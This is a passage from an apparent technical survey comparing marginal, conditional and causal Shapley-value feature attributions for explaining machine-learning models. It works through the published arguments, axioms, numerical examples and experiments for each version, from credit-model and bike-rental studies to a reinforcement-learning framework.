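The features in $R$ follow the distribution $p(x_R)$ in both terms, so there is no indirect effect, which would require this distribution to shift when $j$ joins the coalition. Heskes and colleagues point out that a feature that acts strongly through other features, such as a genetic marker, can therefore receive no credit for that influence. In the view of Janzing and colleagues, this is correct because the influence occurs in the world and is not part of the program's computation.

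For some models the direct effects have a simple form. If the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions $f_j$ of one feature each, then

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

whatever the correlations, for the same reason as in a linear model. One can then read off from $\phi_j$ how the output changes with feature $j$. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show how badly this reading can fail for other models. They plotted the marginal Shapley values for age in a model of heart disease, for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age. But when they raised the patient's age in the program and left the other inputs alone, the predicted risk fell. Raising the age also changes the Shapley values of the other features, and the plot for age does not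 include those changes. A marginal Shapley value averages direct effects over many partly filled-in inputs, so it need not match the result of changing one number in the actual input.

Nor does a direct effect on the output tell anyone what would happen in the world. A model trained to predict drownings may use ice cream sales, and entering higher sales would then raise its prediction, but selling more ice cream drowns nobody. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use this example and work out when such an edit does identify a real cause. Their measure is simpler than a Shapley value. It switches one input between 0 and 1, keeps the others as they are, and averages the change in output over a dataset. They prove that the average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

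- the data include every relevant variable, with none unobserved;
- none of the features is an effect of the outcome;
- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly;
- the independences in the data are exactly those that the causal structure implies.

Few applications meet all four conditions, which limits what a doctor or a loan applicant can do with the result. This does not undermine the argument of Janzing and colleagues, who make no claim about the world outside the program.

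### Axioms for the model instead of the game

Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar position without using causality. The Shapley axioms concern the value function, but users want them to hold for the model. Users want an input that the model never uses to get zero attribution, and they have no particular expectations about a set function built from conditional averages. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restated the axioms as conditions on $f$ and checked which methods met them.

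The conditional version fails the dummy axiom in this form, as the binary example showed. Sundararajan and Najmi also found this failure in a linear model fitted to data on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. They fitted the model with the lasso, a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The model kept three features, with coefficients of 399 for body mass index, 291 for one of the blood serum measurements and 4.9 for blood pressure. The conditional method gave nonzero attributions to the seven features the model does not use. The sizes of these attributions are hard to interpret because the method averaged only over patients who exactly matched the known values. With so few matches, it tends to spread credit evenly regardless of the model.

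Another of their axioms, demand monotonicity, requires that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it never lowers its attribution. Their counterexample is the model $f=100x+y$ with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional attribution to $y$ is about $+16.1$ for the input (1, 0) and $-7.9$ for the input (1, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 therefore lowers its attribution by 24, even though it increases the output by 1. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so conditioning on $y=0$ raises the expected value of $x$, which has the large coefficient. The marginal attributions to $y$ are $-2/3$ and $+1/3$, so they rise by 1, the same amount as the output.

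#### The supposed failure of linearity

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim, incorrectly, that the conditional version violates linearity. Their example has three possible inputs $(x,y)$: (5, 5), which is extremely rare, and (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are equally likely. The functions are $f_1=y^2$ and $f_2=x$, and the input to explain is (5, 5).

They treat $f_1$ as a function of $y$ alone. Its prediction is 25 and its average is 2.5, so $y$ gets 22.5. They treat $f_2$ as a function of $x$ alone, so $y$ gets nothing from it. The sum $f_1+f_2$ is a function of both features, with a prediction of 30 and an average of 3.5. Because $x=5$ or $y=5$ alone identifies the input, the conditional version splits the difference of 26.5 equally and gives each feature 13.25. Linearity requires $y$ to get $22.5+0$, so it appears to fail.

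But the set of features has changed between the calculations. If both features take part throughout, $f_1$ gives $y$ half of 22.5, which is 11.25, and $f_2$ gives $y$ half of the 4 by which its prediction exceeds its average, which is 2. These add up to 13.25, as they should. In general, for a fixed set of features,

$$\mathbb{E}[a f_1(X)+b f_2(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=a\,\mathbb{E}[f_1(X)\mid X_S=x_S]+b\,\mathbb{E}[f_2(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

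so the conditional value function is linear in the model, and the Shapley values are linear in the value function.

The example does show that conditional attributions depend on which features one lists. Adding $x$ to the list for $f_1$ halves the attribution to $y$ even though $f_1$ does not use $x$, which is another instance of the dummy problem. Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity for a pair of small decision trees on the diabetes data. These may have the same cause, since two small trees will often use different features.

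#### Baseline Shapley and its uniqueness theorem

The method that Sundararajan and Najmi recommend is baseline Shapley, which takes the values of all dropped features from one chosen input $x'$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

The baseline can be chosen to suit the purpose of the explanation. A rejected loan applicant may want to hear only about things they can change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only the other features.

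They prove that baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the dummy, linearity and symmetry axioms for $f$, together with demand monotonicity and affine scale invariance, which requires that switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leave its attribution unchanged. (The theorem also takes efficiency for granted and has some minor technical conditions.) The proof reduces the problem to one that economists had already solved:

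1. Shift every feature so that the baseline becomes zero, and flip signs where necessary so that the input has no negative values. By affine scale invariance, the attributions stay the same.
2. Write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease in any feature. By linearity, the attributions are the difference between the attributions for these two functions.
3. Treat each of the two functions as the cost of serving a group of customers with different demands. Friedman and Moulin had proved in 1999 that only one way of sharing such costs satisfies the axioms, and it corresponds to baseline Shapley.

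The extra axioms are necessary because infinitely many methods satisfy the original four when features are continuous. The choice of extra axioms determines which method remains. For example, replacing demand monotonicity with a proportionality axiom leaves only integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$ with a baseline of zero and the input (5, 1), baseline Shapley divides the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs.

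None of these axioms refers to the distribution of the data, so they apply equally to common combinations of features and to ones that never occur. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) wrote axioms that take the density of the data into account and proved that these, too, have a unique solution, which is neither baseline Shapley nor the conditional version. A uniqueness theorem is therefore only as persuasive as its axioms. The dispute with the conditional version is mainly about whether to require the dummy axiom for $f$.

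#### From one baseline to many

The theorem covers a single baseline, but marginal Shapley values are closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi define random-baseline Shapley as the average of the baseline attributions over baselines drawn at random. If the baselines come from the population, this is the marginal version. Merrick and Taly prove the same decomposition:

$$\phi_j^{\text{marg}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\phi_j(x;x')\big]$$

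where $\phi_j(x;x')$ is the attribution to $j$ with baseline $x'$. One can compare the applicant with each of a thousand other people in turn and average the thousand explanations. Merrick and Taly use this to put ordinary confidence intervals on the attributions. It also lets a user look at the separate comparisons before averaging them. The conditional version has no such decomposition, because the people who qualify as comparisons change with the set of known features.

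Averaging over baselines preserves the dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity axioms. It preserves symmetry only if the baselines are distributed symmetrically. Suppose $f=x_1+x_2$, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2, with $x_1$ equal to 2 in 10% of cases and $x_2$ in 50%. For the input (2, 2), the attributions are 0.9 and 0.5, although the model treats the features identically and they have the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value farther from its average contributes more to the prediction's distance from the average prediction, and that a feature exactly at its average contributes nothing. Their reply is convincing if the average prediction is the point of comparison. The example does not favor either the marginal or the conditional version, because the two agree when the features are independent.

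### Experiments with a linear yardstick

Janzing and colleagues also offered numerical evidence. They chose linear models, $f(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j\alpha_jx_j$, because they considered it obvious that the correct attribution for feature $j$ is $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$. They then measured how far the marginal and conditional Shapley values were from this attribution.

The first experiments used simulated Gaussian data. One had three features, with the first coefficient set to zero, and the other had ten, with the first three set to zero. Each of 1,000 runs used new random values for the remaining coefficients, the correlations and the input to explain. The SHAP package computed the marginal values, and the software of Aas and colleagues computed the conditional values. The marginal errors clustered more tightly around zero than the conditional errors, and the most precise results came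 mainly from the features with zero coefficients.

A further experiment used 10,299 samples of smartphone sensor data, with 561 features, recorded while people went about daily activities. The features tend to be correlated because they share a common cause, the activity. In each of 1,000 runs, a linear model was trained to predict one of four randomly chosen features from the other three, and its prediction for a randomly chosen sample was explained. Again, the conditional values were farther from the expected answer.

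These experiments measure error against $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which for a linear model is itself the marginal Shapley value. The marginal "errors" can therefore only come from estimating averages with limited samples. The conditional value differs from this benchmark by definition whenever a correlation shifts credit. In the $10\,x_2$ example, even an exact calculation of the conditional attribution to $x_1$ would count as an error of 4. Janzing and colleagues derive the benchmark by writing $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ as a sum of one term per feature and giving each feature its own term. Supporters of the conditional version dispute that step because they think a feature should also get credit for what it reveals about the others. The experiments show how far apart the two versions are on correlated data, including real data, but not which version is right.

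## The case for the conditional distribution

Aas and colleagues ran experiments much like those of Janzing and colleagues, but with the opposite standard of accuracy. They simulated correlated features, computed what they called the true Shapley values from the conditional distribution, and measured the error of other methods against those values. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, the marginal values had larger errors than any of their own methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. This result is as predictable as the one Janzing and colleagues obtained, so the choice of the conditional value as the true one still needs a defence.

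### The best guess at a prediction

Aas and colleagues think $v(S)$ should resemble the model's prediction for a particular person when only the features in $S$ are known. For example, a loan officer might know only an applicant's income and have to guess the model's score. Income carries information about debts and credit history, so ignoring that information would make the guess less accurate.

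If the penalty for a wrong guess is the squared error, the conditional expectation is the best possible guess. For any other guess $g(x_S)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-v_{\text{cond}}(S))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(v_{\text{cond}}(S)-g(X_S))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $g$, and the second is zero only if $g$ equals the conditional expectation. No cross term appears because the error $f(X)-v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ averages to zero at every value of $x_S$. The best guess depends on the penalty, and for absolute error it is the conditional median, which Aas and colleagues mention as an alternative.

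The marginal value function is one of the possible guesses $g$. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and suppose someone knows only $x_1$. The mean squared errors for two models are:

| Model | Guessing the average prediction | Marginal $v(\{1\})$ | Conditional $v(\{1\})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10x_2$ | 100 | 100 | 36 |
| $10x_1-10x_2$ | 40 | 100 | 36 |

For the second model, a person who knew $x_1$ and used the marginal value to predict the output would do worse than a person who knew nothing. The marginal value is $10x_1$ because it is computed with $x_2$ at its average. In the data, $x_2$ tends to rise with $x_1$, which cancels most of the $10x_1$.

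The dispute is over the premise rather than the mathematics. Janzing and colleagues define $v(S)$ as the average output when somebody sets the inputs in $S$ by hand. This definition doesn't involve guessing anything about a person, so the errors in the table are not evidence against it.

### Credit for what a feature reveals

If $v(S)$ is a best guess, a feature's contribution is how much the guess changes when someone learns the feature's value. Correlated features share credit because they reveal some of the same information, and whichever comes first in an order gets the credit for that shared information.

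In the $10x_2$ example, the attribution of 4 to $x_1$ is the average of 8, its contribution on its own, and 0, its contribution once $x_2$ is known. This makes the attribution harder to interpret than the best-guess argument suggests. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, treat association with an outcome and information beyond the other features as separate notions of relevance. A conditional Shapley value combines the two, so a reader who wants either one would do better to look at the separate contributions.

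Sharing also dilutes credit when many features carry the same information. Suppose a model is $10x_1+3x_2$, where $x_2$ is independent of everything else and $x_1$ has four exact copies among the other features. At an input where every feature is one unit above its average, $x_1$ and its copies get 2 points each, while $x_2$ gets 3. A ranking by attribution then puts $x_2$ first, although the information in $x_1$ accounts for 10 of the 13 points. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues warn in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021) that in models with many dependent features, sharing can make individual attributions too small to be meaningful.

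The usual remedy is to add up the attributions within each group of correlated features. In the example, this restores the group's total of 10 points. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional versions give the same group totals if the groups are independent of one another and the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each group.

Real data often don't meet these conditions. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features summarizing a year of balances and transactions in a customer's accounts. They sorted the features into twelve groups by correlation and summed the attributions in each. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional values lowered it the most according to the marginal values. Aas and colleagues trust the conditional values more because of their simulations,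 but those simulations assumed that the conditional values were the correct ones. The example is better evidence that the choice of distribution can reverse a reason given to a customer, even after grouping, than that the conditional values are right.

### Models that agree on every real input

A different argument starts from the fact that many formulas can describe the same behavior. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, suppose that a few hidden quantities generate a larger number of features. The size of a shellfish, for example, largely determines several of its lengths and weights. If $d$ hidden quantities generate $n$ features with almost no noise, the features satisfy $n-d$ equations of the form

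$$\Psi_k(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0$$

on all real data. Since each $\Psi_k$ is zero there, one can add it to any of the model's inputs without changing a single real prediction. The formula changes, and so does the output for inputs that break the equations.

With two features, the simplest such equation is $x_1-x_2=0$, as when a dataset contains the same measurement twice. Start from the model $10x_2$ and add $c$ times this difference:

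$$f_c(x_1,x_2)=10x_2+c\,(x_1-x_2)=c\,x_1+(10-c)\,x_2$$

Every choice of $c$ gives the same predictions on real inputs. At the input $(1,1)$, the marginal attributions are $(c,\,10-c)$, so they can be any pair that adds up to 10, including $(1000,-990)$, depending on $c$. The conditional attributions are $(5,5)$ for every $c$.

The conditional result holds in general. $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ averages the model's output over real inputs only, so two models that agree on all real inputs have the same $v(S)$ for every $S$ and therefore the same Shapley values. Frye and colleagues conclude that conditional values describe how the model depends on the information in a feature rather than on the feature's symbol in the formula.

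They consider this important for audits. Suppose the other features determine a person's gender. A developer can then write gender as a function of those features, substitute it into the model, and get a program that makes the same decisions without reading gender. The new program's marginal attribution to gender is zero, but its conditional attributions are the same as the original model's. Frye and colleagues also found a marginal attribution of zero when they used an approximate version of this trick on census data.

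#### When models agree only approximately

Features in real data seldom satisfy an equation exactly, so the argument needs a version for models that nearly agree. Miroshnikov and colleagues supply one. For any two models $f$ and $g$ with finite variance,

$$\sqrt{\sum_j \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi_j^{f}(X)-\phi_j^{g}(X)\big)^2\Big]}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]}$$

where the $\phi_j$ are conditional Shapley values. In words, the conditional explanations of two models are never farther apart, on average over the data, than their predictions are.

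One of their examples shows how different the marginal version is. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two noisy readings of the same quantity, which has variance 1, and let $x_3$ be independent of both. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions of the models $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $2x_1+x_3$ typically differ by only 0.14. For an input with $x_1=x_2=1$, the marginal attribution to $x_2$ is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, while the conditional attribution is 1 in the first and 0.99 in the second.

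The gap can be much wider. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions of the model $10x_1-10x_2$ stay close to zero, but its marginal attributions at $(1,1)$ are 10 and $-10$. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that no bound like the one above exists for marginal values when features are dependent enough.

This matters to anyone who retrains a model regularly. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants which attributes counted against them. Two versions of a credit model trained a few months apart may make nearly the same decisions with different formulas, so explanations based on marginal values could list different reasons for the same applicant.

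The argument is weaker at moderate correlations, because the models' predictions are no longer similar. At a correlation of 0.8, the predictions of $10x_1$ and $10x_2$ typically differ by 6.3. The distance between their conditional explanations is 5.2, and between their marginal explanations 14.1. The conditional explanations are still more stable, but one would expect explanations to differ when the predictions are this far apart.

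Ignoring the formula also has a drawback, as $f_{1000}=1000x_1-990x_2$ shows. If a sensor drifts and the model receives $(1,\,1.1)$, the output is $-89$, whereas $10x_2$ would return 11. An engineer would have seen this danger from the marginal attributions of 1000 and $-990$, but not from the conditional attributions of 5 and 5. An explanation that is the same for all models that agree on the data cannot show how they behave when the data change.

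### When the model matches the data

Frye and colleagues take the connection with the data one step further. Let the model output a probability $f_y(x)$ for an outcome $y$, such as default, and suppose that training has brought it all the way to the true probability $p(y\mid x)$. Then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\int p(x'_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,f_y(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,dx'_{\bar S}\;\to\;\int p(x'_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,dx'_{\bar S}=p(y\mid x_S)$$

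The last step applies the law of total probability, averaging the probability of $y$ over the possible values of the dropped features, each weighted by its probability given $x_S$. Marginal draws use different weights, so the integral does not simplify this way.

In the loan example, $v(\{\text{income}\})$ becomes the actual default rate among people with the applicant's income. When income comes first in an order, it contributes the difference between that rate and the overall default rate. The attributions measure how well each feature predicts the outcome, and the calculation no longer uses the model. For numerical outcomes, Miroshnikov and colleagues similarly prove that if the outcome equals $f(X)$ plus noise independent of the features, the conditional attributions for the model and the outcome are identical.

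#### The drug-consumption check

No trained model reaches this limit, so Frye and colleagues tested how close an ordinary one comes. They trained a random forest on survey data to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD. Its ten yes-or-no features recorded whether the person had taken each of ten drugs, including ecstasy and mushrooms. The model was right for 82.2% of people in the test set, where the classes were split 57 to 43.

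With so few possible answers, they could sample the conditional distribution directly. To fill in the dropped features, they picked a random person from the test set who had given the same answers on the known ones. They then averaged the attributions over people, always explaining the probability that the forest gave to the correct answer. An average of this kind says how much of the forest's accuracy each feature accounts for. (Accuracy here means that of a guesser who draws answers at random from the forest's predicted probabilities.)

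For comparison, they trained a separate random forest on each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ subsets of the ten features. Each forest's accuracy served as the value of its subset, so a feature's Shapley value was the average gain in accuracy from adding it to the inputs. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional values but not with its marginal values, which divided up the accuracy differently. The marginal value function also predicted the original forest's output less accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.063 against 0.044 for the conditional one.

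If conditional values from one model nearly match the results of retraining on every subset, a researcher can skip training the other 1,023 models and still find out which survey questions are worth asking. Frye, Rowat and Feige propose this use of the conditional value function for feature selection in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019).

The check is narrow evidence. It uses one dataset with ten binary features, and it compares averages over many people rather than explanations of single predictions. It also supports a particular reading of the conditional version, as a measure of how well features predict the outcome. An auditor who suspects that a model has learned something false would not want an explanation that approaches a description of the data as the model improves. However, the conditional values stop depending on the model only in the limit, and for a badly fitted model they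 still explain what that model predicts.

### Does averaging over orders assume causes?

Rozenfeld objects that the conditional version treats correlation as causation. The objection rests on the fact that, with two features, the conditional Shapley values are the average of the asymmetric Shapley values for the two opposite causal directions.

The identity is true, but it follows from the definition of a Shapley value. Every Shapley value is an average over orders, and any order can be described as a causal story in which the features that come first are the causes. Suppose two features are independent with mean 0 and the model is $f=x_1x_2$. At $(1,1)$, the order with $x_1$ first gives attributions of $(0,1)$, and the order with $x_2$ first gives $(1,0)$. The Shapley values are the average, $(0.5,0.5)$, under the marginal, conditional and causal versions. Neither feature causes the other,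 and using the marginal version does not require assuming that either does.

So the charge has to rest on what happens within a single order. Rozenfeld treats the known features as if somebody had set them. In that case, if setting $x_1$ shifts the distribution of $x_2$, there must be a causal arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and when $x_2$ comes first the arrow must point the other way. A supporter of the best-guess argument treats the known features as observed, and an observer can reason in both directions. For example, one can infer the temperature from the season or the season from the temperature, although only the first inference runs from cause to effect.

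The identity also depends on which causal values one averages. Rozenfeld uses asymmetric values, which keep a single order for each causal direction. Heskes and colleagues keep both orders and put the causal assumption into the value function. For the $10x_2$ example, their causal values are $(4,6)$ if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and $(0,10)$ if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. The average of the two, $(2,8)$, is halfway between the marginal and the conditional values.

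When $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the causal $v(\{1\})$ equals the conditional one and the causal $v(\{2\})$ equals the marginal one. When $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the reverse holds. Averaging the two cases therefore gives a value function halfway between the marginal and conditional ones. Shapley values are linear in the value function, so the averaged attributions of any two-feature model are also halfway between the marginal and conditional ones. Someone who accepted the approach of Heskes and colleagues and considered the two directions equally likely would arrive at this average rather than the conditional version.

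Frye, Rowat and Feige accept the averaging but interpret it differently. They recommend giving every order equal weight when nothing is known about which features cause which. Each piece of causal knowledge removes some orders from the average. On this view, the conditional values imply no causal claim that later knowledge could contradict.

The underlying dispute is whether an attribution has to be causal. Rozenfeld holds that it does, because explaining a prediction means finding out how the model produced it. Raskutti and colleagues hold that statistical and causal relevance answer different scientific questions and are not rival estimates of the same quantity. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* defends the conditional version on the same grounds. It grants that the marginal version has a sound causal interpretation and says that its own target is "not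 a causal query".

That reply works only if supporters of the conditional version keep to it, and they do not always do so. The same paper also describes its results as a statement of "model-internal feature use", although in one of its simulations the method credits a feature that the model does not use. Aas and colleagues justify the dummy axiom by saying it would be "very odd" to give a nonzero value to a feature with no influence on the prediction, but their own method does this whenever such a feature is correlated with one that has influence. A bank customer who reads that a feature "contributed" 4 points is unlikely to understand this as a statement about information. Rozenfeld's objection is a good reason to label conditional values carefully, but it does not show that they are incoherent.

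### Conditional values in recent work

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extends the best-guess argument to agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state of its surroundings. To explain an action, one has to decide how the agent would act if it could see only some features of the state.

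To find what an agent would do if it knew only some features, Beechey and colleagues average its action probabilities over all the states that it visits and that match the known features. They prove that, of all policies that use only those features, this one deviates least from the original in mean squared error. They reject retraining the agent with fewer features, because the new agent would be solving a different problem and might behave nothing like the original. They also reject marking features as missing with a special value, because there is no reason to expect the agent to handle a value that never appeared in its training.

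Their example of a self-driving car shows how much this choice matters. At a junction, a road sign gives the direction and distance to the destination, and the car turns right. If the car would choose at random without the direction, the direction gets the full credit of 0.5 for the turn. If the distance alone would also have made it turn right, each feature gets 0.25. In both cases, the car behaves the same way when it sees the full sign.

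The conditional definition can produce the second explanation even for a car that never reads the distance. If a sign saying "10 miles" appears only at junctions where the car turns right, the distance reveals the turn. Beechey and colleagues use conditional values for most of their work but say their framework also allows marginal ones. Their theorem applies the argument of Aas and colleagues to a new setting, so it persuades only those who already want $v(S)$ to be a best guess.

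*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds significance tests. It measures a feature's importance by how much learning the feature reduces the squared error of the best guess, averaged over the data and over the orders in which features can be learned. In one simulation the model is $2x_1+x_3$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Learning $x_2$ reduces the squared error by 2.56 if it comes before $x_1$ and by nothing if it comes after, so its importance is 1.28. With 500 data points, the conditional test gave a significant result for $x_2$ in all 60 repetitions. A marginal version did so in only 5%, the false-alarm rate expected for a feature with no importance.

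The paper then tests models of concrete strength and California house prices, each with eight features, and finds all sixteen features significant. For concrete, the age of the sample ranks first, followed by the amounts of cement and water, as engineers would expect. But significance is easy to reach here, because a feature's conditional importance is zero only if it never improves the best guess, whichever other features one already knows. Any feature that carries information about one the model relies on will therefore be significant, given enough data, even if the model does not use it.

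## The case for the causal distribution

Supporters of the causal version want to credit each feature for what it causes. Their version includes the indirect effects that the marginal version leaves out but, unlike the conditional version, counts them only from cause to effect.

### Setting a fact instead of an input

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) adapts an example of Pearl's to show that marginal attributions miss indirect effects. A model predicts whether a pavement is slippery. Its inputs are the season, whether it is raining, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet, but its output depends only on the sprinkler and the wetness. The marginal attribution to the season is therefore zero, even though the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, and so a change of season would change the prediction.

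Heskes and colleagues want such root causes to get credit, so they refuse to separate a program's inputs from the real features behind them. Janzing and colleagues' argument depends on that separation, but Heskes and colleagues do not claim to have found an error in the argument.

The causal diagram of Janzing and colleagues allows interventions on the real features as well as on the program's inputs. If a loan applicant's actual income changes, their debts may change too, and the program then receives new figures for both. The causal value function is the program's average output over what would happen after such a change.

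The causal distribution is more useful for somebody who plans to act on an explanation. A patient who reads that their weight added 5 points to a risk score will try to lose weight. Doing so will probably change their blood pressure as well, and the next score will reflect both changes.

*Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite view. It argues that when the task is to explain a model, the relevant causal graph is trivial, with one layer of arrows from the inputs to the output. On this view, how weight affects blood pressure is a medical question, not part of explaining the model. The two sides want to explain different things, so neither can refute the other on this point.

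### Direct and indirect effects

When feature $j$ joins the known set $S$, two things change at once. The model receives the actual value $x_j$ instead of a random one, and the features that remain dropped, again written $R$, may respond to it. Heskes and colleagues separate these changes by adding a halfway point, at which the model already receives $x_j$ but $R$ still follows its old distribution. The contribution of feature $j$ is then the sum of

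$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,x_j,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_j,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\big]$$

$$\text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,x_j,X_R)\mid do(x_S,x_j)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,x_j,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\big]$$

The halfway term has a plus sign in one part and a minus sign in the other, so it cancels and the two parts always add up to the whole contribution. Averaging each part over the orders splits the Shapley value in the same way.

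For the model $5x_1+10x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and their correlation is 0.8, the parts are:

| Order | $x_1$ direct | $x_1$ indirect | $x_2$ direct | $x_2$ indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ first | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| average | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The causal attributions are therefore 9 and 6. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 in the program adds 10, but the direct effect of $x_2$ is only 6 on average. This is because when $x_1$ joins first, it raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 0.8, so $x_2$ then adds only 2. A "direct effect" in this sense depends on the feature's expected value before it joins, so it can differ from the marginal attribution.

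One can split conditional Shapley values the same way by replacing intervention with observation. The indirect effect of $x_2$ is then 2 instead of 0, because observing $x_2$ changes the expected value of its cause. Supporters of the causal version object to giving a feature this kind of credit.

### From a rough causal order to a distribution

To use the causal value function, one has to draw the dropped features from $p(x_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))$, usually without being able to run an experiment. If the full causal graph is known and no hidden variable affects more than one feature, there is a simple formula:

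$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))=\prod_{j\in\bar S}p(x_j\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(j)$ stands for the direct causes of feature $j$. One goes through the graph from causes to effects and draws each dropped feature given its direct causes, using the set value of any cause that is known.

Suppose the only known feature in the pavement example is that the sprinkler is on. To sample from the causal distribution, one draws a season from its usual distribution, then rain given that season, then wetness given the rain and the running sprinkler. The sprinkler doesn't affect which season is drawn, whereas under the conditional distribution it would, because a running sprinkler is evidence of dry weather.

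Few people can draw a complete causal graph of their features, so Heskes and colleagues instead ask the user to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For each group with more than one member, the user also judges whether the remaining dependence among its members comes from a hidden common cause or from the members influencing one another. The result is a causal chain graph, which has arrows between groups and undirected links inside them.

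The formula becomes a product over groups $G$:

$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))=\prod_{G\ \text{confounded}}p(x_{G\cap\bar S}\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(G)})\;\prod_{G\ \text{mutual}}p(x_{G\cap\bar S}\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(G)},\,x_{G\cap S})$$

Each group's factor is conditioned on the group's known members if the members influence one another, but not if they are confounded, because setting one confounded member does not change the distribution of the others. Every factor is an ordinary conditional distribution, so software that can estimate conditional Shapley values needs only a different sampling routine to estimate causal ones. The *shapr* package now offers this, and Jullum and colleagues explain that its users must specify the causal order and decide which groups are confounded.

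The sampling pseudocode from Heskes and colleagues draws the dropped members of a confounded group independently of one another, while their formula draws them jointly. The formula is correct, because two features that share a hidden cause stay correlated when nobody sets either of them.

A user who knows nothing about the causal order can put all the features into one group, but still has to decide what explains their dependence. As with two features, confounding leads to the marginal distribution and mutual influence to the conditional one. Olsen lists both as special cases in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, part of the *shapr* documentation. For this user, the causal framework only restates the choice between the marginal and conditional distributions.

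### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues tested their method on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained an XGBoost model, which adds up many small decision trees, on 80% of the days. Its seven features were:

- the number of days since the start of 2011, to capture the upward trend in rentals;
- two variables that together encode the time of year;
- the temperature, the "feels like" temperature, the wind speed and the humidity.

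They put the trend first, the two seasonal variables second and the weather variables third. They treated the seasonal variables as confounded and the weather variables as influencing one another, since they had no better way to describe the effects within the weather group.

Across the test days, the marginal values attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal values attributed high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter much more to the season.

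The contrast is clearest for two days in 2012. On October 10 the temperature was 13 degrees and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On December 3 it was 13.27 degrees and the model predicted 6,241. The marginal explanations of the two predictions are nearly the same and attribute them almost entirely to temperature. The causal explanations attribute them to both season and temperature, and they differ between the days because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric Shapley values put most of the weight on the season.

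The study shows that the versions can give noticeably different explanations of a real model. It has no independent measure of which explanation is better, and Heskes and colleagues rely on the reader to find the causal one more natural.

The setup is also flawed, because the season's large share of the credit depends partly on a Gaussian approximation. The day count determines the time of year exactly, and Olsen's replication code computes both seasonal variables from it. In an exact calculation, the season would therefore add nothing when it enters after the day count, and part of its credit would go to the day count. Heskes and colleagues assumed that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, which can represent only linear relationships and so misses most of this dependence.

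### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige had proposed a different way to use causal knowledge a year earlier. They kept the conditional value function and changed the weights on the orders:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\Big[v(\mathrm{pre}_j(\pi)\cup\{j\})-v(\mathrm{pre}_j(\pi))\Big]$$

where the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Equal weights give ordinary Shapley values, and unequal ones generally give up symmetry.

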